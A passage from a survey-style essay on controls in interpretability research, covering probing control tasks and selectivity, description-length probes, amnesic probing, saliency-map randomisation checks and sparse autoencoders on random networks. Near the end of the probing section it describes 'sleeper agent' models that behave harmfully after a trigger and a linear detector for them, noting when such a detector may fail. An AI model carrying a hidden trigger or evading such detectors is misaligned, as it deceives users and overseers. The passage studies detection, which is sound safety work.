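Here α is a distribution over weights that she and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution she arrives at by training. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the tags *yᵢ* given the activations *xᵢ*. A weight that needs an exact value takes more bits to encode than one that can stay imprecise, so a large probe's code gets longer as it uses more of its capacity. Training also removes unnecessary units. A probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

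The table gives accuracy (%) and code lengths in kilobits of 1,024 bits. Layer 0 consists of word vectors that ignore context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random | Variational code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, selectivity is negative because the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Yet the random tags have a much longer code length, because the probe needs more data or a more complex set of weights to learn them. Their code length was also longer across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten. Code length varied less than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% versus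 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% versus 97.48%), while the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart.

Description length and selectivity rank the layers differently. Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity, as it did in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the result on the control task. Subtracting the online code length for real tags from that for random tags gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, so layer 2 is again ahead. Researchers still have to decide whether difficulty with random tags should count in a layer's favour.

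Voita and Titov also compared trained and untrained layers on seven tasks. For part of speech, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% with training and 95.7% without, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. They report that the variational and online codes agree, but in their results the two disagree on layer 2 for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code is shorter without training (54.3 against 56.8), while the online code is shorter with training (55 against 65).

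Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the 2020 position. They conceded that the earlier analysis had not properly accounted for limited data, and redefined information as what a probe can extract after seeing *N* examples:

information after *N* examples = *H*<sub>θ</sub>(*T* | *N* examples) − *H*<sub>θ</sub>(*T* | *R*, *N* examples)

The first term is the cross-entropy of a predictor that uses only how common each tag was in the examples, and the second is the cross-entropy of the probe. The value starts at zero and, for a flexible enough probe, approaches the ordinary mutual information as data accumulates. In between, processing a sentence can make information easier to extract, and an activation can make the probe's predictions worse. With very few examples, BERT and two similar networks gave negative information about English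 dependency labels because the probes overfitted to the networks' high-dimensional activations, while fastText already gave positive information.

Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure to description length, which grows without limit as the dataset grows. Dividing description length by the number of labels would largely fix this problem. The two approaches are otherwise similar, since both reward activations from which a probe learns quickly. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues had already argued that researchers should report the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, because either is easy to game on its own. Within about a year of recommending the best-performing probe regardless of size, the same group was measuring how complex a probe must be to perform well.

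### A prompt that memorises

Selectivity depends on the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a case where this assumption fails.

One group of researchers wanted to avoid attaching a classifier. They gave GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and read the tag from its prediction of the next token. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix, 200 vectors placed before the text that act as an instruction. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy (%) on part-of-speech tagging and on its control task.

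| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Selectivity | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Commonest tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | – | 12.58 | 6.58 |

By selectivity, prompting is the worst of the three methods. By the untrained network, it is the best, since it learns almost nothing there beyond the commonest tag. (The linear probe saw only the last layer and the MLP a mixture of all twelve, so those two are not strictly comparable.)

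With prompting, accuracy on the random tags falls by 67 points when the weights are random, even though the tags are equally arbitrary for both networks. It also falls by 24 points with the MLP and 13 with the linear probe, so the effect is not limited to prompting. To memorise a tag for "bark", a probe must first recognise "bark", which is easier from some activations than from others. This explanation fits Voita and Titov's finding that codes for the random tags get longer from layer to layer in ELMo.

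Selectivity is still useful for comparing ordinary probes on the same activations, where any difference in control accuracy must come from the probes. Comparisons between layers or networks are less reliable, because a layer's selectivity can rise when word identity is harder to recover from it, even if it encodes no more grammatical information. Prompting complicates comparisons even on a single network, because the prefix works inside GPT-2 and can use its trained layers to memorise the control labels, which an external classifier cannot do.

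The untrained network is also an imperfect test, because its noise may prevent the prefix from learning, as Li and colleagues suggest. If it does, the 7.66% is a poor measure of how much the prefix can learn by itself, and the 74.48% on the trained network shows that the prefix can learn a good deal.

### Information that a network does not need

All these measures concern how well a probe can decode a property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether successful decoding means that the network needed the property for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, 69,652 of about 393,000. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They trained a comparison network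 on a random sample of the same size, then probed both networks for tense.

With one design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when tense was constant and 82.9% when it varied, where guessing would give 50%. Across four designs and three properties (tense, whether the subject was singular, and whether the object was singular), holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Memorised words cannot explain these results, because the probe's training and test data had different target words.

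Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same design. But even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

The filtering was imperfect because the rules for identifying tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem. The networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and half of the strings contained a *c* at a random later position. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that networks can encode a property that the task does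 not require, and that a failed probe may be more informative than a successful one.

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by erasing that property and observing how the network's predictions change. Elazar and colleagues recommended Hewitt and Liang's selectivity for ordinary probing but argued that it does not suit an erasure experiment. They used the word "selectivity" for a different control, designed to check that erasure had removed only the intended property. After erasing part of speech from BERT's activations, they gave the correct tag back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing tag could explain the earlier drop.

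For coarse tags, accuracy on visible words recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%. For dependency labels, it rose only from 7.1% to 73.8%, compared with 94.1% before erasure, so the procedure had also removed something else. Even a full recovery is weak evidence that nothing else was removed, because retraining can compensate for other losses. The coarse tags passed this check, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found a much smaller effect with LEACE, which suggests that INLP had damaged more than part of speech.

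The pattern of errors is better evidence that BERT uses part of speech. When the word was hidden, erasing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while removing random directions left it at 84%. For nouns, accuracy fell only from 43% to 34%. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb instead 3,982 times, up from 200 before the erasure. General damage would not obviously produce this confusion.

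Elazar and colleagues also found that the layer where a probe best extracts a property need not be the layer where that property matters most. When words were masked, probes extracted part of speech well only towards BERT's last layers, but erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

Many researchers use a simpler test: they remove only the direction that a probe found and check whether the network performs worse. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that this usually leaves the information in place. Suppose an activation holds the same yes-or-no value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy gives (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The network may also fail if it relied on the first copy, or perform as well as before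 if it used the second. Neither result establishes whether the network needs *y*.

Jiang trained small networks to track a changing state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. The experiment covered 15 combinations of network and task, with four training runs each. In 58 of the 60 runs, a new probe trained after one direction was removed came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

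Jiang then used INLP, as in amnesic probing, to find and remove many directions. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. A researcher who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks did not depend on the information.

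Removal was often incomplete in the improved test as well. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 removed directions, out of 128, before a probe's accuracy fell to chance. In one of them, a new probe still scored 86% on a two-way choice. The damage from removal shows that the network needed something in those directions, but the property itself was still readable. Jiang finds the same fault in single-direction removal. Checking for what remains is still useful and takes only one more probe, which INLP has trained at every step since 2020.

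### Which measure to report

The rival proposals reinforced the view that a probing result needs a comparison. Pimentel and colleagues agreed with Hewitt and Liang on this point, and Voita and Titov used control tasks to test their own method, as did Li and colleagues. But the proposals also made the expected comparison less specific. A missing control task no longer meant that researchers had neglected the problem, because they might have reported a gain or a code length instead.

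Belinkov suggests matching the measure to the claim. He recommends control tasks for properties of words, control datasets like those of Ravichander and colleagues for properties of sentences, a measure of complexity for claims about ease of extraction, and an intervention for claims about use. This works well when the measures address different questions, but it helps less when several address the same one. For part of speech, ELMo's first layer scores better on accuracy and code length, while its second scores better on selectivity. Belinkov does not specify which result should prevail or require authors to report both.

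Researchers can therefore pick a convenient measure. Li and colleagues used two checks that gave conflicting results for their own method, and they concluded that the control task, which gave the unfavourable result, rested on a false assumption. They had good evidence for this and published both results. If they had reported only the other check, an untrained network, readers would have seen their method win every comparison.

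## How far control tasks spread: citations compared with practice

After 2020, researchers who trained a probe could choose among several comparisons, and nobody required any of them. Counting citations of Hewitt and Liang doesn't show how many chose a control task, because papers cite them for different reasons. Some cite them after running a control task. Others cite them to explain why they didn't run one, to give background, or to dispute the method, as Li and colleagues did after running it.

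A paper can cite Hewitt and Liang in two of these ways. The main text of *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites them, along with Belinkov, to justify linear probes as "simple enough to read what a state encodes". An appendix cites them again for two control tasks the researchers ran. The paper would have counted as one citation even without the appendix. The main text's claim is also a generous reading of Hewitt and Liang, whose linear probe still scored 71.2% on random tags.

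A citation count can miss researchers who use control tasks, because someone who learns about them from a survey may cite only the survey. A high count would be good evidence that researchers know about control tasks, but weak evidence that they run them.

### How researchers cite interpretability work

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how interpretability research influences natural language processing. Its citation graph contains papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. This comes to 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The study also includes a survey of 138 people in the field.

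A random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. But the most-cited interpretability papers were cited most often as background, according to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers that labels citations as background, use of a method or comparison of results. Methods came second and results third. For the most-cited papers overall, many of which introduced popular models or datasets, methods came first.

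These figures describe groups of papers, and no breakdown seems to have been published for Hewitt and Liang's paper alone. Their paper may differ from the general pattern because it proposes a procedure, while many influential interpretability papers are known for a finding. Even a citation labeled "methods" wouldn't establish that a researcher ran a control task, because the researcher might only have followed Hewitt and Liang's advice to shrink a probe's hidden layer.

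Mosbach and colleagues also found that most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. They assigned papers to research areas with a classifier that recognised only 42% of the interpretability papers in one hand-checked sample, so they probably counted some citations from within the subfield as outside citations. But the finding also holds among the conference papers whose area is known, where 1,437 of 2,283 citations (63%) came from other areas. Many of the researchers citing this work from other areas would have no reason to run a control task, because they use interpretability findings without training probes themselves.

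The survey has a similar limitation, because it asked how interpretability research influenced respondents' work but not which safeguards they used. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said that interpretability research gave them research ideas, and only 6.5% of all respondents said that it did not affect their work. The closest the survey came to asking about safeguards was an open question about what the field lacked. Mosbach and colleagues analysed 42 answers, and only about 10% of them, or roughly four people, mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. They still recommended that the field urgently build consensus on how to use and evaluate its methods, which they would have had less reason to do if controls for probes had already become routine.

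Their graph also starts from only two conferences. It doesn't start from the BlackboxNLP workshop, the main machine learning conferences, or the forums where mechanistic researchers published much of their work, so it is poor evidence of whether control tasks reached the mechanistic community.

### Studies that kept the word types

In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) stayed close to the original control task. They tested whether language models use shared information to represent related categories, such as verbs and auxiliary verbs. To check that their part-of-speech probe, a small MLP, was not too powerful, they assigned each word one of 17 labels at random and trained the probe again. It scored 96% on the real tags and 63% on the random ones. They judged this 33-point gap, called selectivity, to be in line with that of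 probes other researchers had accepted.

Starace and colleagues report the control task as a routine safeguard, with a paragraph on the method and two sentences on the result. They treated selectivity as a test to pass, although Hewitt and Liang had set no threshold. Their selectivity of 33 points is also hard to compare with the 4.5 points of Hewitt and Liang's default MLP, because the two studies used different texts, whose training and test vocabularies may overlap to different degrees. Starace and colleagues also stopped the control training after as many steps as the real task had taken. Voita and Titov found that random tags are harder to learn, so stopping then may have lowered the control accuracy and raised the selectivity.

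Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of African-language texts with part-of-speech labels. They followed the original method, including drawing common tags more often, and tested seven language models on six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer for five languages, but not for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attribute this to the small amount of text from Igbo and related languages in the models' training data. Random tags may instead have been easier to memorise in Igbo, for example because the test sentences reused more words from the training sentences, and selectivity alone can't rule this out.

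They ran no control task for their other two tasks. One was classifying news articles by topic, where there is no word type to attach a random label to. The other was finding names, which can span several words, as in "Dar es Salaam", and it was not obvious how to extend the random labels to such spans. For both tasks, they compared the language models with untrained networks. This comparison showed that, for news topics in Luganda, some layers of the trained models did worse than the untrained network.

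These decisions were reasonable, and Aduah and Meyer explained them. But a yes-or-no count of papers with control tasks would be misleading, because this paper would count as a "yes" even though its control covers only one of its three tasks.

### Shuffled answers

The control had already taken a different form by 2021. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested whether language models encode geography. They trained probes to predict the coordinates and population of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories, and to decide whether two countries share a border. For the control, they shuffled the answers among the examples, retrained the probes and averaged the results of ten shuffles. On the border task, the probes scored 81% to 87% with the real answers and 49% to 52% with the shuffled ones.

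Liétard and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang and call the difference between task and control accuracy selectivity, but their control does not measure memorisation in the same way. They shuffle the answers among pairs of countries, so knowing the label for France and Spain does not help a probe predict the label for France and Italy. Every probe should therefore score about 50%, however much it can memorise. A control closer to the original would shuffle the countries themselves. For example, it might assign all of Germany's neighbours to Iceland in both the training and the test pairs. A probe that had memorised that "Iceland" has many neighbours could then use this in new pairs, and its score would show how much this memorisation helps.

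For coordinates and populations, where there is no accuracy to subtract, they introduced a ratio:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

An MLP probe predicting city coordinates from the larger of two BERT models had an error reduction of 0.585, so its average error was 41.5% of the control's. The probes in the study were still typically wrong by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. The control is easy to beat because a probe trained on shuffled coordinates can do little better than always guess a central location.

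Liétard and colleagues' comparison with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, was more demanding than their shuffled control. On borders, the probe scored 84.9% with Word2Vec and 85.6% with the smaller BERT model. Both scores were about 35 points above the shuffled control, so that control alone would not have shown how close they were to each other. They concluded that modern language models encode little more geographic information than Word2Vec.

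Jiang, whose probes read the changing state of small networks, also reports a shuffled control and calls it selectivity. Jiang gave each string the full label sequence from another string and repeated this with ten shuffles. When the state was whether the string so far had an odd or even number of ones, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. The real probes must therefore have learned more than how common each state is at each position. The control doesn't measure how much the probes could memorise, because a label sequence learned for one string is useless for another.

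### Positions in place of words

The chain-of-thought study shows how to keep the logic of the original control task when the data contain nothing like a word type. The researchers took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation a success if the answer was correct, and trained linear probes to predict these labels. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the study needed controls for position.

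The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over 25 tasks, with selectivity in brackets.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.552 (0.284) |
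| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 (0.197) | 0.532 (0.263) |

Giving each position one random label works like giving each word type one random tag. The reasoning for most questions has a fortieth word, just as many sentences contain "bark", so a probe that memorises the label for position 40 can use it on new questions. The scores of about 0.6 show that the probes could do this to some extent. When the real labels are shuffled within each position, the control scores are close to chance, so differences in success rate between positions explain little of the real result.

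Question difficulty remains a possible confound. The shuffling mixes labels from different questions, which also removes any difference between easy and hard ones, so a probe that had only learned to recognise easy questions would beat this control too. The averages also don't show that the probe for Qwen failed on a task about judging causes, where it reached only 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042.

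The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on one task works on another. They kept the within-position control but dropped the one that assigns a random label to each position, because one task's random labels have no connection with another's. Average selectivity fell to 0.145 for Llama and 0.123 for Qwen, but selectivity was positive for more than 580 of the 600 task pairs in each model.

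The next table compares these versions of the control. Scores for the chain-of-thought study are AUROC for Llama, and the others are accuracy.

| Study | Randomisation | Can memorised labels help on test data? | Real score | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang, linear probe | One tag per word type | Yes | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Starace and colleagues | One tag per word type | Yes | 96% | 63% |
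| Liétard and colleagues, borders | Answers shuffled among pairs | No | 81–87% | 49–52% |
| Jiang, odd or even | Label sequences swapped between strings | No | about 100% | about 50% |
| Chain-of-thought study | One label per position | Yes | 0.836 | 0.615 |
| Chain-of-thought study | Labels shuffled within each position | Only the success rate of each position | 0.836 | 0.552 |

A probe scores clearly above guessing on a control task only when something from the training data, such as a word, reappears in the test data with the same random label. Otherwise, selectivity is roughly the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of guessing, a comparison researchers could already make before 2019.

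### A definition without word types

Hewitt and Liang write in their abstract that control tasks "associate word types with random outputs". In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe a control task without mentioning word types. They write that it assigns random labels to inputs to break any real relationship between the activations and the property.

Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo show how much this omission could matter. Their linear probe and MLP were almost equally accurate on the real tags (97.2% and 97.3%), but selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 points showed that the MLP was far better at memorising. If every token had instead received its own random tag, neither probe could have predicted the tags of new sentences, so both would have scored at the guessing rate. If that rate were 13%, the selectivities would be 84.2 and 84.3 points, which would make the MLP look slightly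 better than the linear probe and hide the memorisation that the control was designed to detect.

Barez and colleagues may simply have shortened the description, and a reader who looks up the original will find the missing detail. But a reader who follows their definition literally could run the weaker test and report a very high selectivity. Barez and colleagues also say that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but even the original control can't establish this, because a probe's selectivity also depends on how easily it can identify words from the activations.

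Belinkov's 2021 survey can't have started this change, because Liétard and colleagues were already shuffling answers that year. The survey's description of control tasks falls between the two versions. Belinkov formally defines a control task only as a mapping from inputs to random labels, but explains in the text that the task measures memorisation of word types and suits properties of words.

### What surveys pass on

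Belinkov's survey, which appeared less than two years after control tasks did, made them part of a general procedure for probing. It starts with a researcher who gets a probe accuracy of 87.8 and doesn't know whether that is high or low. Belinkov recommends a lower bound, such as an untrained network or simple word vectors, and an upper bound, such as human performance, the best published result or a model trained directly on the task. He then adds control tasks and the rival measures from 2020, all in the same notation. A researcher could read a few pages for an overview of the dispute and choose a comparison without reading each proposal.

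Later authors did use the survey in this way, at least as a reference. The chain-of-thought study cites it alongside Hewitt and Liang in support of linear probes, and Barez and colleagues cite both to make the point that an accurate probe does not show what a model uses. The norm could plausibly have spread through the survey, though a citation can't show where an author first learned of control tasks.

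Surveys also pass on mistakes. For example, Belinkov's survey repeated Zhu and Rudzicz's poorly supported conclusion that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent. A reader who relied on the survey would have had no reason to expect the two measures to favour different probes.

The advice became firmer between the two surveys. Belinkov left room for judgement and recommended control tasks for properties of words. Barez and colleagues made control-task baselines a standard for probing studies in general. That standard would seem to cover probes for deception, which is a property of whole statements. But the same survey's definition of a control task would lead a researcher probing for deception to use shuffled labels, which are a weaker test.

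### Probes without control tasks

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how many probing papers report a control, either for linguistic probes or for the newer probes for truthfulness and deception, though one may exist. An audit would need to sample papers that train probes, whether or not they cite Hewitt and Liang, and record which comparison each paper made for each task. Neuroimaging researchers have audited the statistical thresholds used in brain-scan studies in a similar way. The studies described above are not a suitable sample because they all cite Hewitt and Liang, which excludes papers written without knowledge of control tasks.

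In research on truthfulness, interventions may have partly replaced control tasks. Barez and colleagues point to two studies, from 2023 and 2024, that used a probe to find a direction in the model's activations and then shifted the activations along it to see whether the output changed. This tests a stronger claim than a control task does, because it checks whether the direction affects the model's behavior. Two examples aren't enough to establish how common the practice is.

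When Barez and colleagues give an example of a successful safety probe, they mention no control task. The example comes from a 2024 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the input, and then to behave harmfully. MacDiarmid's team built a detector from a small set of prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In one pair, the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the other, and scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. The detector separated inputs with and without the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99.

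A control task based on word types would add little here, because memorising labels from a few questions and answers could not help the detector identify a trigger absent from those examples. It would be more useful to compare the detector with directions unrelated to danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions can separate the two groups. If so, the detector's success is weak evidence that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous.

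Barez and colleagues defend the example by arguing that a safety filter only has to detect the behaviour, not explain it. This is a good reason not to demand a causal test, but a weaker reason to omit a baseline, because anyone who wants to use the detector on another model needs to know why it worked on this one. If it worked because the trigger caused an unusually large change, it could fail on a model where the hidden behaviour causes a smaller change.

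## Randomised controls from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

A control task randomises labels, so it suits only methods that learn from labels. Randomising the network's weights is a more general check, because every interpretability method is applied to a network. If a method gives much the same result for a network with random weights, the result is poor evidence of what training added. Conneau and colleagues made this comparison for probes in 2018. Another group proposed it for saliency maps in the same year, and SAE researchers took it up from 2023. But these groups compared different things, so failing the check means something different for an SAE than for a saliency map.

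### Saliency maps that ignore the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that several popular kinds of saliency map look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image. A saliency map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation of why a classifier answered "bird", but an edge detector, which uses no classifier or training data, outlines the bird too.

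To find out which maps depend on the classifier, Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in stages:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

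They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it correctly predicted more than 95% of those labels on its training images, then compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network. The idea of training on shuffled labels came from a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. Hewitt and Liang also related their control tasks to that experiment in 2019.

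The table shows what happened to six kinds of map when the weights became random.

| Method | Score for each pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes as the pixel changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Importance of the surrounding region, from gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but dropping negative values at each step back through the network | Map hardly changes |
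| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel's value multiplied by the average gradient between a blank image and the real one | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided backpropagation and its variant failed outright. A map that looks the same after the network's weights are randomised cannot help anyone debug the network. When the network had been trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation.

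For the last two methods, the maps stayed similar to the originals if Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but if they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline of the input remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero, and only the digit shows up.

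### Disputes over the verdicts

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who had helped develop integrated gradients, replied to an early version of the work in 2018. They argued that the signs of attribution scores carry meaning and that their method passes the test when researchers keep the signs. Later critics questioned the test itself.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the results. For example, an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too, so the two maps can match even if the method describes both networks accurately. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the researcher tests.

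They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should depend on a part of the image that a random one would not. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

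This shows that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the weights. For an ordinary photograph of a single object, however, the map may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The evidence is also limited to example maps, although Yona and Greenfeld knew what the correct maps should look like. They concluded that the check is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods passed once the task was suitable.

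Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two tests. They blurred the image regions with the highest saliency scores and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test but did worse on the randomisation test.

They traced part of the conflict to SSIM, a common measure of image similarity that Adebayo and colleagues had used. For two maps *A* and *B*, one of its factors is

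(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + *C*) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*)

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance between the maps, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an excellent score for changing when the weights change. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives the plain gradient an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy.

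Randomising the top layers also changes the network less than one might expect. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 image classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate saliency map should stay similar too. Even without skip connections, strong activations in the untouched lower layers tend to dominate the later layers. Binder and colleagues proved that if the activations in one region are at least ten times as large as those in another region of the same size, random weights make the weaker region contribute more to the next unit at most about 3% of the time.

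Binder and colleagues accepted that randomising a model's weights should change the explanation. They objected to ranking methods by the size of that change, and recommended using the test only to check whether the explanation changes at all.

The check became familiar in image classification anyway. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects in a picture, and developers began to run it on their own methods. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces a new kind of saliency map, has a section headed "Sanity Check" in which the maps change as the weights become random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) has one too, and concludes from the low similarity between the maps that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Binder and colleagues had shown three years earlier that this doesn't follow, because a map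 of random dots would also pass. Developers adopted the check more readily than they heeded the warnings about what passing it means. Three papers are too few to show how common the check is, but these treat it as an ordinary part of introducing a method.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers often use a language model instead. The model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation, such as "verbs of motion". In a test called fuzzing, a language model receives the explanation along with texts in which some words are marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activated the feature. A high score means the explanation predicts the feature's activity well.

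In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version had the weights from just before training began. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Some of these kept the trained embeddings, the input vectors that represent each word or piece of a word. As a control, they also fed the trained network a different random vector for each occurrence of the same word.

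For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of SAE reconstruction accuracy were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest model, random weights did lower the fuzzing scores.

The likely reason is that language is already sparse before any network processes it. Suppose a word's vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many possible features and is mostly zeros. A random matrix *W* turns this into

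*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the same few features are active. An SAE can therefore find real structure in a random network, although that structure comes from the text. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made word vectors look sparser. They left open whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

The features of trained and random networks differed in their entropy, which Heap and colleagues used to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. A feature active only on "bark" has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on eight verbs has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks it stayed low, so their features mostly detected one word or a few. Such features are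 easy to explain and get high fuzzing scores. But entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, because it was also high in the control, where the features had no clear meaning.

Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title places the fault in the metrics rather than the SAEs, which fits the evidence better, since entropy did distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

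SAE developers seem to have accepted the result with a similar qualification. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who both work on SAEs, replied on Twitter that the results were valid but partly explained by the automated scoring procedure. This second-hand summary of a brief exchange is weak evidence of what SAE developers in general thought.

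### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomised the SAE and left the network alone. They had proposed a new SAE design of their own the year before.

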